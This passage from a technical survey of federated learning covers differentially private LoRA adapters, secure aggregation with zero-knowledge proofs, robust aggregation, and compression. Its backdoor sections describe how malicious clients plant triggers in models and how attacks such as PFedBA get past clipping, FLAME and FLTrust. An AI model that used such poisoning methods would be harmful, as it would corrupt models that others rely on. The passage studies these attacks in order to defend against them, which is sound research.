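Their own method also varies the adapter's rank during training, which avoids a search for the best rank that would use up privacy budget. All clients in a round use the same rank, because different ranks would produce messages of different lengths and break the privacy guarantee. With a million clients and ε = 2, accuracy fell by less than 2% and the word error rate in speech recognition rose by less than 7%, compared with adapters trained without noise. This is the smallest loss in performance from privacy of any result here for large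 models, and it depends on having a million clients to share the noise.

When only a few organisations take part, they cannot hide any one participant this way, so they usually settle for record-level protection. *Differentially Private Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Model Using Federated Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested record-level protection using DP-LoRA, a method in which each client adds its own noise, with five clients. The table gives the average score over three general and three medical tasks.

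| | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 68.5 | 64.7 | 60.4 | 56.8 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 58.9 | 55.7 | 50.2 | 51.4 |

Llama-7B lost about 4 points at ε = 10 and 12 points at ε = 2. But the individual scores are erratic. Even without noise, ChatGLM-6B answered only 44% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Part of the loss comes from the way adapters work. They change the model by the product BA, so noise in both matrices gives

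(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A.

The last term grows with the square of the noise level. Freezing A removes this term but leaves the adapter less able to learn, a dilemma that Wen, Xu and colleagues (2025) also describe in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*. In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train A and B in alternate steps, so that only one receives noise at a time. Their method, LA-LoRA, also replaces each value in the noisy gradient with a weighted average of itself and its four nearest neighbours in the matrix. This roughly halves independent noise and does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only values that are already noisy.

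The next table gives accuracy at ε = 1 on two image datasets with eight clients and on QNLI with 20 clients. QNLI is a language task about whether a sentence answers a question.

| | Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train A and B together | 30.2% | 56.0% | 84.1% |
| Freeze A | 39.3% | 61.9% | 85.1% |
| Alternate between rounds | 43.9% | 67.9% | 86.3% |
| LA-LoRA | 60.7% | 74.6% | 88.7% |

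Relaxing the guarantee to ε = 3 raised LA-LoRA's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by only 1.3 points. Dividing the data more evenly among clients, still at ε = 3, raised it by another 19 points. Sharing one adapter among clients with very different data may therefore cause most of the accuracy loss that appears to come from privacy. Personalisation could reduce that loss, but the experiment did not test this because every client used the same adapter.

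The ε values bound what an outsider can learn from the finished model. The bound on what the server can learn is weaker by a factor of √(n/q), where q is the share of clients that take part in each round. An ε of 1 becomes 4 for the image tasks and 10 for QNLI.

### Does the noise also stop backdoors?

User-level differential privacy limits how much any one client, including a malicious one, can affect the model. Ignoring δ, one client's participation can multiply the chance of a successful backdoor by at most e^ε. This guarantee weakens quickly as attackers join, because the factor for f malicious clients is e^(fε). At ε = 1, that is 2.7 for one client and 148 for five. The guarantee also requires the server to do the clipping, because malicious clients can skip any step assigned to them.

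Naseri and colleagues gave early evidence that noise works better than this bound suggests. They trained a digit classifier on 2,400 clients. Each round included 24 clients, one of them malicious. A single white pixel in the corner of the image triggered the backdoor.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clip at length 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clip at length 5, little noise | 16% | about 90% |
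| Clip at length 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Server adds noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Server adds noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Each client adds noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62–69% |

They concluded that differential privacy protects better than the alternatives. But clipping at length 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as the strongest privacy setting and kept about 12 more points of accuracy. For a server that only needs to defend against backdoors, tight clipping without noise would be the better choice.

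More attackers weakened the protection. With ten malicious clients among 100, the attack still had a 20% success rate when the server added noise at ε = 3, and ordinary accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. When each client was supposed to add its own noise and the attackers did not, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. Noise from honest clients also makes their updates differ more, which increases the unavoidable error of robust aggregation.

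Later attacks are harder to stop. The attacks by Fenaux and colleagues got past clipping alone, and PFedBA got past FLAME, which both clips and adds noise. FLAME's noise is meant to remove backdoors, not to reach a particular ε, so this does not show how PFedBA would perform at ε = 1. But differential privacy limits only an attacker's influence on training, and the attacker may need very little influence if the trigger is made of features that an honestly trained model already relies on.

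## Can a server reject harmful updates that it is not allowed to see?

Robust aggregation rules compare the clients' updates with each other or with a trusted update, so the server has to see each one. But individual updates can reveal private data, so secure aggregation hides them from the server. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, call the two requirements "fundamentally at odds".

Researchers have found several ways to check updates without revealing them. Some check only a simple property, such as length. Others rely on a second server or on special hardware that clients have to trust. Most also make the clients' messages much larger.

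### How masks cancel

In the most common form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so 113 becomes 13 and −12 becomes 88. A and B agree on 31, A and C on 58, and B and C on 12.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
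| A | 4 | +31, +58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | −31, +12 | 88 |
| C | 2 | −58, −12 | 32 |

The messages add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of the three updates. A single message reveals nothing about a client's update, because the random masks make every value from 0 to 99 equally likely. In practice, clients round each parameter to a whole number and mask it. Two clients only need to agree on a short seed, from which both generate the same long list of masks.

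If C drops out after agreeing on the masks, the other two messages add up to 81 instead of 11, because nothing cancels the 58 and the 12. Clients prepare for this with secret sharing. For each seed, a client picks a random polynomial of degree d whose value at zero is the seed, and gives every other client one point on the curve. Any d + 1 points determine the seed, but d points reveal nothing about it. The remaining clients send the server their points for C's seeds, and the server uses them to recover the seeds and subtract the leftover masks.

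If C was only slow, its message could arrive after the server has rebuilt C's pairwise masks. To keep the server from reading that message, each client also adds a second mask that it shares with nobody. The other clients help the server remove either a client's pairwise masks or its second mask, but never both.

The masks also hide attacks. If A sends 54 instead of 4, the total becomes 63, and the server cannot detect that anything is wrong or identify who changed it. For this reason, *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as a complement to secure aggregation.

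### Proving that an update is short enough

A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove to the server that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. The client first sends a commitment, a short value that fixes its update without disclosing it. The client then proves that the committed update satisfies a rule and that its masked or encrypted message contains the same update.

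The usual rule is a limit on the update's length. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, check it using the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. To prove that an update x is no longer than B, the client finds whole numbers for which

B² = ‖x‖² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄².

For x = (3, −2, 1) and B = 5, one solution is 25 = 14 + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0². If x were longer than B, the four squares would have to add up to a negative number, which is impossible. The client commits to the four numbers and proves the equation without revealing them. The cryptography works with remainders, so a very large number could wrap around and look small. The client therefore also proves that none of the numbers is large enough to wrap around.

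In two earlier protocols, RoFL and ACORN-detect, the server has to abandon the aggregation when it detects a cheating client, so a single cheater can stall training. ACORN-robust identifies the cheaters and removes their contributions, but with n clients this takes 6 + O(log n) message rounds within each training round. Armadillo takes three message rounds regardless of the number of clients.

An Armadillo client encrypts its update with a key of only 256 numbers. The encryption is additive, so the sum of the keys decrypts the sum of the updates. The client splits its key among a committee of 512 other clients. After checking the proofs, the server forwards the shares to the committee. A member who receives a bad share sends a complaint with evidence, so malicious members cannot get honest clients removed. The members then add up their shares of the remaining keys, and the server reconstructs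 only the total key. The server can ignore a client that drops out before sending its update.

Ma and colleagues compared the two protocols in a simulated network of 1,000 clients, with 1% to 10% of them malicious and updates of different lengths.

| | Armadillo | ACORN-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of messages | 3 | 9–13 |
| Waiting time per round | about 12 s | 22.5–25.5 s |
| Total time | 37–55 s | at least 203–341 s |

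Each additional round of messages also makes the other rounds slower. Both protocols could lose at most 10% of clients across all rounds, so the one with more rounds could lose fewer in each and had to wait longer for slow devices. The comparison is partly an estimate because nobody had implemented ACORN-robust. Ma and colleagues estimated its clients' computing time by counting operations and did not include the server's.

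For an update of about 16,000 values, an Armadillo client needed 15 seconds of computation on an Apple M4 processor and uploaded 660 KB, about 20 times the size of the same values at 16 bits each. The client spent almost all of that time proving that numbers were small. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and consider language models out of scope. If the time kept growing in proportion to the update's length, the 4.19 million adapter parameters from the earlier example would take a client more than an hour per training round.

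Another protocol, EIFFeL, lets clients prove any property of an update, not just its length. But each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, which rules out large groups.

### What a limit on length can stop

In the first example of a poisoned average, six clients sent 1 and an attacker sent −13 to make the average −1. With a limit of 1, the attacker can send nothing lower than −1, which gives an average of 0.71. Limits work well against attacks that depend on scaling up an update. Ma and colleagues cite tests in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost stopped backdoor attacks of this kind.

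A limit on the length of an update does not restrict its direction, and in the *Hammer and Anvil* tests a single malicious client could plant a backdoor while staying within the limit. Such a limit can also reduce the influence of honest clients with unusual data, as clipping for differential privacy can.

The server also has to choose the limit without seeing how long the updates are. Clients could report, through secure aggregation, whether their update is within the current limit. The server would learn only how many updates are within it, and could use that number to adjust the limit. Malicious clients could lie, but each could change the count by at most one.

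The same proof can support user-level differential privacy. A server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot clip them itself, but it can use the proof to check that clients have done so.

### Clients that calculate their own trust scores

FLTrust is a more selective filter that weights each update by its similarity to one the server computes from trusted data. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the clients calculate these weights and prove that they did so correctly.

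The first of two servers publishes the trusted update. Each client calculates its own score, multiplies its update by the resulting weight and encrypts the weighted update and the score. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it did all these steps correctly. The second server checks the proofs, rejects clients whose proofs fail and adds up the remaining encrypted updates. The first server, which holds the decryption key, decrypts only the totals. Together, the two servers could decrypt any client's update, so clients have to trust them not to collude.

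The table gives times and sizes for two clients.

| Number of parameters | 9,000 | 152,000 | 304,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client encrypts | 3.3 s | 41.8 s | 76.0 s |
| Client creates the proof | 1.0 s | 5.0 s | 8.4 s |
| Second server checks both proofs | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| First server decrypts the total | 3.1 s | 40.1 s | 77.8 s |
| Each client uploads | 4.4 MB | 64.9 MB | 127.8 MB |

The proof adds little overhead compared with the encryption. It takes up 803 bytes, and neither its size nor the time needed to check it depends on the size of the model. Checking time depends on the number of clients, and checking 128 proofs took 47 seconds.

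With 19,000 parameters, a training round took 38 seconds with ByzSFL. A round took 3,224 seconds, 85 times as long, when a server calculated the scores on encrypted updates. RoFL, which checks only the length of updates, took between 122 and 131 seconds. The absolute times are uncertain, because Fan and colleagues also report a total of 13 seconds for ByzSFL with the same number of parameters.

The proof shows that a client calculated its score correctly, but not that its update is harmless. Clients receive both the trusted update and the data behind it, so a careful attacker can try out many harmful updates and send one with a high score. Fan and colleagues' argument that an arbitrary update will get a low score does not cover this case. The PFedBA backdoor attack already got past an FLTrust server, even though that server could see every update.

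### Two servers that filter masked updates

Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, also use FLTrust, but the servers do nearly all the work. A client adds a random mask r to its update g and sends g + r to the first server. It gives the second server the seed of the mask. Neither server can recover g alone, but together they can calculate its length from

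‖g‖² = ‖g + r‖² + ‖r‖² − 2(g + r)·r.

If g is the single number 3 and r is 10, this gives 169 + 100 − 260 = 9. The first server knows g + r and the second knows r, so only the last term requires them to combine what they know. The second server encrypts the mask r and sends it to the first, which multiplies each encrypted number by the matching value of g + r and adds up the results. The second server then decrypts only the sum. The similarity to the trusted update needs no encryption, because both servers know that update and each can calculate its part.

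Multiplication under encryption is slow. Qin and colleagues measured 2.9 milliseconds for one encrypted operation, about 58,000 times as long as an ordinary multiplication. They therefore compress the masked update first, by multiplying it by a random matrix that turns d numbers into k. With probability at least 1 − δ, this changes the squared length by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

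k ≥ (4 + 2 ln(1/δ))/ε².

For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, about 330 numbers are enough to represent a compressed update from a model of any size. Qin and colleagues used about 1,120 for an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. The servers use the compressed updates only to calculate how much weight each update gets, then average the full updates, so compression does not remove detail from the model.

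Compression reduced computation by a factor of 25 to 35 and traffic between the servers by a factor of 17, compared with the same scheme without it. Computation fell much less than the number of encrypted operations, probably because other steps still involve every parameter. The clients' uploads did not shrink. Each masked value takes 64 bits, so the adapters in the running example would need 34 MB instead of 8.4 MB.

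Accuracy stayed stable when up to 40% of clients were malicious, under attacks that included flipped signs, wrong labels and updates optimised against other aggregation rules. Qin and colleagues did not test backdoors. The second server also learns the length of each client's update and its similarity to the trusted update.

The encryption in these tests was weak. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a 512-bit number, and researchers first factored a number of that size in 1999. A secure key would be at least four times as long and would slow down every encrypted operation.

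Some protocols need less trust in the two servers. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes Elsa, which keeps honest clients' updates private even if one server and some clients are malicious. Elsa also fails if both servers collude. Ma and colleagues object that collusion is hard to rule out when one organisation owns both servers. Two hospitals could each run a server, but a phone company would have to find an independent partner.

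### Trusted hardware, public proofs and votes

Some processors contain an enclave, a protected area whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. Clients can check which program the enclave runs before sending it their encrypted updates. The program decrypts the updates inside the enclave and can apply any aggregation rule, including the median or FLAME, at close to normal speed. Fan and colleagues accept that enclaves offer strong security but object that many deployments lack the hardware. Clients also have to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves several times.

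Clients may also want to know whether the server filters fairly. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients publish commitments to their updates. The server then proves that it calculated the similarities correctly, applied the agreed threshold and weighted the accepted updates as promised. An outside auditor can check these proofs without seeing any update or learning how many clients the server rejected. The proofs protect clients from dishonest filtering, but they do not keep updates private from the server, which has to know the updates to create the proofs.

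TIERSECAGG replaces the sum with a majority vote. Each client submits only the sign of each value, so no client has more than one vote per parameter. Ordinary secure aggregation would reveal the exact tally, and a tally of 3 from three clients would show that all of them voted +1. Joo and colleagues reveal only the winner. With three clients, the tally x can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the formula

(13x − x³)/12

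turns it into −1 or +1. Clients can evaluate such a formula on secret shares of x without revealing x itself. Error correction repairs the result if some devices drop out or send wrong shares, but it cannot recognise a malicious vote. Using only signs can also make models much less accurate, as it did in the Bad-PFL backdoor tests.

### Encrypting the adapters of a language model

*FedShield-LLM* (Mia and Amini, 2025) applies homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, to language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each client trains a LoRA adapter, sets the smallest values of its update to zero and encrypts the result. The server adds up the encrypted updates, and whoever holds the private key decrypts the total. The share of values set to zero (the pruning rate) rises from 20% to 50% by round 200.

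Encrypting adapters with 30 million values took about 15 seconds per client, and decrypting the total took less than a second. Unlike differential privacy, encryption does not add noise that lowers accuracy. Mia and Amini report that the model gave better answers when trained with encryption than without it, measured by similarity to GPT-4o's answers to seven questions. Encryption cannot improve a model, so this difference must have another cause, such as pruning or chance.

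The main cost is message size, which follows from the encryption settings. Each ciphertext holds 8,192 values and consists of two polynomials with 16,384 coefficients each. With these settings, the software stores a coefficient as four 64-bit numbers, so one ciphertext takes

2 × 16,384 × 4 × 8 bytes ≈ 1.05 MB.

The 4.19 million parameters in the running example would fill 512 ciphertexts, or 537 MB, which is 64 times their unencrypted size. Packing the bits more tightly would reduce this to about 380 MB. Pruning does not help, because an encrypted zero takes as much space as any other value. Clients could leave out the zeros only if they all pruned the same positions or revealed which they had pruned.

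The next table compares the methods' resource use for one client with these adapters, assuming that it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The computing times come from different machines.

| | Upload per round | Time at 1 MB per second | Client's cryptographic work | What the server can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8.4 MB | 8.4 s | None | Anything |
| Two servers with compression | 34 MB | 34 s | Adding a mask | Similarity to a trusted update |
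| Armadillo | 134 MB | 2.2 min | About 65 min | Length |
| FedShield-LLM | 537 MB | 9 min | About 2 s | Nothing |
| ByzSFL | 1.8 GB | 29 min | About 20 min | Similarity to a trusted update |

Mia and Amini consider larger uploads acceptable between organisations with fast connections. For phones, only the two-server method looks practical at this size.

FedShield-LLM does not protect against malicious clients. A client could multiply its update by 1,000, and the server would add it to the others without detecting the change. The experiments used three honest clients with similar data, so they did not test such an attack.

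The private key is another weak point. In the experiments, the server used it to decrypt the total and evaluate the model, but the same key would also decrypt each client's update. Splitting the key among several parties would prevent any one of them from decrypting an update alone.

The decrypted total can also leak information. With three clients, any two can combine their updates and subtract them from the total to get the third client's update. Mia and Amini argue that pruning would still protect that client, and they tested this by running the DAGER attack on unencrypted updates. The table shows how closely the reconstructed text matched the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

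| Pruning rate | None | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average match | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

At a pruning rate of 50%, the target in the main experiments, the attack did slightly better than without pruning. Mia and Amini attribute this to shorter, more formulaic output, which raises the share of reconstructed words that are correct. But the attack also recovered a larger share of the original words (52%, up from 49%), which shorter output does not explain. Pruning at this rate has not been shown to protect against the attack.

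### What a single sum means for personalisation

Ditto, FedRep and FedBN work well with secure aggregation because clients personalise their models locally and the server needs only one average. Methods that give each client its own weighted average are much harder to protect. In the three-client example, the server receives the sum A + B + C = 13. If it also received 2A + B + C = 17 to build a second client's model, it could subtract the first sum from the second and find that A = 4. With 100 clients and 100 different weighted sums, it could usually work out every update.

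Grouping clients raises a similar problem, because the server needs a separate sum for each group. It could run secure aggregation within each group, but it would then know each client's group, and updates in small groups would be combined with fewer others, which gives them less privacy. Alternatively, every client could send a message for every group, with zeros for the groups it does not belong to. This hides membership but multiplies the upload size by the number of groups.

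Even a single sum per round can leak information about a client's update if the participants change. If A, B and C take part in one round and only A and B in the next, the difference between the totals gives an estimate of C's update. A malicious server can also send clients different models, for example so that every update except the victim's is zero. Ma and colleagues suggest that clients send the committee a fingerprint of the model they received, so that it can exclude clients whose fingerprint differs from the majority's. Methods that deliberately send different models to different groups would need a separate check for each group.

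A server could compromise by using secure aggregation within small random groups and then taking the median of the group totals. If ten of 100 clients were malicious, an attacker would be present in 27% of groups of three on average, 42% of groups of five and 67% of groups of ten. The median is reliable only if most groups contain no attacker, so groups could have at most about six members, and each client would be hidden among only five others.

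## Can privacy, robustness and low communication be guaranteed together?

Clients can add noise to their updates instead of encrypting them. The server then sees every update and can filter out unusual ones, but the noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, which makes malicious ones harder to spot. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated how much accuracy is unavoidably lost when noise and filtering are combined.

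### The lowest error anyone can guarantee

They assume a curious server and n clients with m records each, of whom f are malicious. Every honest client protects each of its records with (ε, δ)-differential privacy before it sends anything. The error is the trained model's average loss on honest clients' data, minus the lowest loss any model could reach. Leaving out constants and logarithms, no algorithm can guarantee an error below

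d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n)·1/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G²,

where d is the number of parameters and G² is the heterogeneity.

The first term is the error due to privacy alone, which clients can reduce by training fewer parameters. The middle term appears only if clients need both privacy and robustness. It equals the first term multiplied by f/d, so it is tiny for a large model. The last term is the error due to malicious clients alone, which is unavoidable and is the same as for robust aggregation without noise. The table gives the three terms for the language model in the running example, with 20 clients, four of them malicious, 10,000 records per client and ε = 1.

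| | 4.19 million adapter parameters | All 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| Both together | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Robustness alone | 0.2·G² | 0.2·G² |

The proof uses records of length about 1, so an error of 3.5 would mean the model had learned practically nothing. These figures are rough because the constants are missing.

The proof treats training as estimating a mean and handles each term separately. For the first term, suppose all clients hold the same m records. The result is then an estimate of those records' average, but the server has queried the same records n times, which weakens the privacy guarantee from ε to about ε√n. An earlier theorem limits the accuracy of any estimate with that guarantee, which gives the first term. The last term comes from the argument that a server cannot tell unusual honest clients from attackers.

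The middle term comes from a case in which one client holds real records, f clients hold only the value −1, and the rest hold only +1. Any n − f clients could be the honest ones, so the server's result must be close to the average of every such group. Allouah and colleagues show that this result can be used to estimate the first client's average, with an error at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the result's error. Privacy prevents anyone from estimating that average with a squared error below about 1/(ε²m²), so the result's error must be at least (f + 1)/(n − f) times that amount. The argument is one-dimensional, so d does not appear in it.

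The theorem requires a very small ε, at most 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))), which is 0.013 in the example. Allouah and colleagues note that they could drop this condition in exchange for a looser bound. They also give an algorithm that matches the bound, up to a logarithmic factor, for ε up to ln(1/δ), which is 11.5 when δ is 10⁻⁵. For ordinary values of ε, clients can therefore reach roughly this error, but the theorem does not rule out a lower one.

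The guarantee also covers only single records. Protecting everything a client holds would mean treating each client's dataset as one record, so m = 1. With ε = 1, the first term for the adapters would then be about 210,000, so 20 organisations could not protect their whole datasets this way. A low error does not rule out a backdoor either.

### If clients trust the server

With a trusted server, privacy and robustness can help each other. A robust estimate barely moves when one person's data changes, so a little noise is enough to hide the change. Making an estimate private also limits how much any one participant can influence it. Proofs of this typically assume that all honest participants' data come from the same distribution.

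When honest clients send different updates, a robust rule can be very sensitive to one of them. Suppose four clients send 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a fifth changes its update from 0 to 1. The average moves from 0.4 to 0.6, but the median moves from 0 to 1. To hide that client's change, the server would have to add five times as much noise to the median as to the average.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, reduce this sensitivity with an algorithm called ByzULDP. Before aggregating, the server mixes each client's message with the previous round's noisy result:

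β·(previous result) + (1 − β)·(client's message).

The previous result is already public, so only the second part needs protection. If β is 0.9, the client's influence on the new result falls to a tenth, and so does the noise needed to hide it. The model also reacts more slowly to new gradients.

They prove that, for strongly convex losses, the error left after many rounds has the lowest possible order. For the squared gradient, that order is

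(f/n)·G² + (1 + f/n)·dG²·log(1/δ)/(ε²(n − f)²).

This guarantee covers each client's whole dataset. With ten malicious clients among 100, the privacy term is only 36% larger than it would be if all 100 were honest. In theory, the combination therefore carries only a small penalty when clients trust the server, even if their data differ.

### What it takes to match the bound

The matching algorithm for a curious server is Safe-DSHB. Each client clips its gradients, adds noise and keeps a running average of the noisy gradients across rounds (momentum), which smooths out some of the noise. The server combines these averages with a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA).

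The usual definition of (f, κ)-robustness limits a rule's squared error to κ times the total variance of the honest updates. This limit is weak once clients add noise, because the total includes the noise in all d parameters. SMEA meets a stricter definition that counts only the variance in the direction where honest updates differ most. The server searches every subset of n − f clients for the one whose updates have the least variance in their most variable direction, then averages those updates.

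For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the known guarantee has an extra factor of d. This makes the middle term f times the first term instead of f/d times. In the example, the middle term rises from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.008 and becomes larger than the first.

SMEA's accuracy requires so much computation that only small groups of organisations could use the rule. With 20 clients, four of them malicious, the server has to compare 4,845 subsets. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets, and checking them at a million per second would take 200 days for each round.

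The bound also covers only the loss on training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, studied the gap between a model's loss on training data and on new data, using a version of Safe-DSHB without momentum. When privacy is weak, adding noise widens the gap. Malicious clients can still tell whether a particular record is in the training data and use this to make the robust rule react strongly to that record. Once the noise is strong enough to defeat such membership inference, adding more narrows the gap. Leaving out constants, the switch happens at ε around √ln(1/δ), or 3.4 for δ = 10⁻⁵. But a small gap does not make a model useful, since a model that has learned nothing has no gap.

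### Noise that cancels between clients

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CafCor, a method that gets closer to the accuracy possible with a trusted server without needing one. It protects each client's whole dataset. As in secure aggregation, every pair of clients uses a secret seed to generate noise that cancels in the sum. Each client also adds a small amount of independent noise.

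The masks in secure aggregation make each message look random, whereas CafCor's noise is only as strong as differential privacy requires, so the server can still compare updates. Most of the noise cancels out when the server averages them. Malicious clients can prevent some of it from cancelling by leaving out the noise they share with honest clients. They can also give their seeds to the server, so honest clients need to add somewhat more noise.

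CafCor replaces SMEA with a much faster rule called CAF. Every update starts with a weight of 1. The server finds the direction in which the weighted updates vary most, and lowers each update's weight according to how far it lies from the average in that direction. The furthest update gets a weight of zero. The server repeats this until the total weight falls below n − 2f, which takes at most 2f steps. It then returns the weighted average from the step with the smallest maximum variance.

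Allouah and colleagues tested a version of CAF that takes time of order f·n·d·log d. For the adapters, with 100 clients and ten attackers, that is about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per round, three times as many as Krum needs for its pairwise comparisons. CAF's guarantee is slightly weaker than SMEA's, with a κ of 0.84 instead of 0.56 in this case.

Without constants and logarithms, the main term in CafCor's error is (f + 1)·d/(n²ε²). The table compares this with the alternatives for 100 clients, with ten attackers where a method's error depends on the number of attackers.

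| Method | Error from privacy, relative to a trusted server |
|---|---|
| Trusted server adds noise, no attackers | 1 |
| CafCor | 11 |
| Clients add only independent noise | 100 |
| CafCor with the trimmed mean instead of CAF | 1,000 |

The last row shows that cancelling noise is not enough without a suitable aggregation rule.

When five of 100 clients were malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. Training with a trusted server and no attackers gave the same accuracies. Accuracy on digits fell by eight percentage points when the malicious clients also gave their seeds to the server. With only independent noise, training struggled to exceed 30% accuracy, even without attackers.

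These results required an ε between 26 and 40. At those values, the formal guarantee allows an attacker to become practically certain that a given client took part. All clients also had similar data. CafCor preserves accuracy well compared with other private methods, but the tests do not show good accuracy with a meaningful privacy guarantee.

Another test isolated the effect of CAF, using record-level privacy with an ε of 13.7 and noise levels set for a trusted server. Against attackers who flipped labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy, while the trimmed mean and both medians were only slightly above 50%. MultiKrum matched CAF against this attack on Fashion-MNIST but did much worse on digits and against attackers who flipped signs.

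Every pair of clients can easily agree on a seed when the clients are a few organisations, but a million phones would form about 500 billion pairs. Phones also drop out, and noise shared with a missing client does not cancel.

### Weaker assumptions about the gradients

The proofs for Safe-DSHB and CafCor assume that no record's gradient is longer than some fixed C. This assumption fails even for fitting a mean by least squares, where the gradient grows without limit as the estimate moves away from the data. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) instead assume only that gradients change smoothly and that the randomness from sampling batches rarely produces extreme values. Their proof covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, and any aggregation rule that meets the usual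 definition of robustness.

In Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, each client keeps an estimate of its own gradient. It calculates the difference between its latest smoothed gradient and this estimate, clips the difference, adds noise and sends the result. It then moves the estimate a small step towards the gradient. As the estimate approaches the gradient, the difference shrinks, so clipping distorts it less. The server keeps a similar running estimate for each client and applies the robust rule to those estimates.

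The guarantee is still too weak for large models. With h honest clients, the bound on the squared gradient is of order R + R^(2/3), multiplied by a factor that depends on the starting point, where

R = √(d/h)/ε + √(f/n)·√d/ε + √(f/n).

For the adapters, with 90 honest clients, ten attackers and ε = 1, R is about 860 if the unstated constants are 1. A bound this large would not guarantee that training improves the model. The middle part of R is three times the first because proofs for general robust rules do not limit the effect of the number of parameters as the proof for SMEA does.

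In tests on handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients and ε between 3 and 23, the algorithm matched or beat Safe-DSHB. The attackers flipped labels or sent a reversed and enlarged copy of the honest average.

### Why compression can help attackers

All of these methods send full-size updates. A common way to shrink an update is to send only a few randomly chosen values and scale them up to compensate. This works with plain averaging because the errors tend to cancel, but they can distort the results of a rule that compares updates.

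Suppose two honest clients have the same update, (1, 1, 1, 1), and each sends only one value, multiplied by four. If they choose different positions, the server receives (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). Compression has increased the squared distance between the updates from 0 to 32, and this added heterogeneity makes malicious updates harder to detect.

The simplest remedy is for all clients to use the same positions in a given round, so that identical updates stay identical. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) combines this with momentum and proves tight robustness guarantees under standard assumptions. Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, instead make honest messages more alike by giving every device the whole dataset and assigning overlapping tasks, an approach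 that federated learning rules out.

Another remedy is the random projection from the two-server protocol, which roughly preserves the distances between updates if all clients use the same matrix. It also reduces uploads if clients send only the k projected numbers instead of all d, but the server must then convert the aggregate back into d numbers.

In *FED-DPROC*, Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and Bitar (2025) have each client add noise for differential privacy before compressing its message, so compression does not change the privacy guarantee. The server applies a robust rule to the compressed messages and decompresses only the result. They call compression "robust-compatible" if the whole procedure, including decompression, still meets the definition of robustness. In the running example, compressing by a factor of 10 would reduce each client's upload from 8.4 MB to 0.84 MB.

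However, the proof of robustness wrongly assumes that decompression multiplies a vector's squared length by less than four. The paper's matrix has d columns of length 1 but only k rows, so decompression must multiply the squared length of some vectors by at least d/k. This factor is 10 at the lowest compression rate tested and 50 at the highest. The aggregation error can grow by the same factor, so the guarantee is much weaker than stated.

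Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, account for this factor by taking smaller steps. The number of rounds in their guarantee then grows roughly in proportion to d/k. If each upload is a tenth of the size but training takes ten times as many rounds, clients upload the same amount in total. Training may take fewer rounds in practice than the proof allows for. Like FLTrust, the method needs reliable data on the server, and it does not provide differential privacy.

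Compressed updates worked better in the Fed-DPRoC tests than the corrected theory suggests. The tests used 15 clients with moderately different data, and three of the clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10 with little noise, the trimmed mean reached 56% to 64% accuracy across six attacks when clients compressed their updates by a factor of 10. Compressing by a factor of 50 lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points, with the same number of rounds.

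Privacy cost more. The next table gives results for Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean and tenfold compression.

| | Little noise | ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 75.8% |
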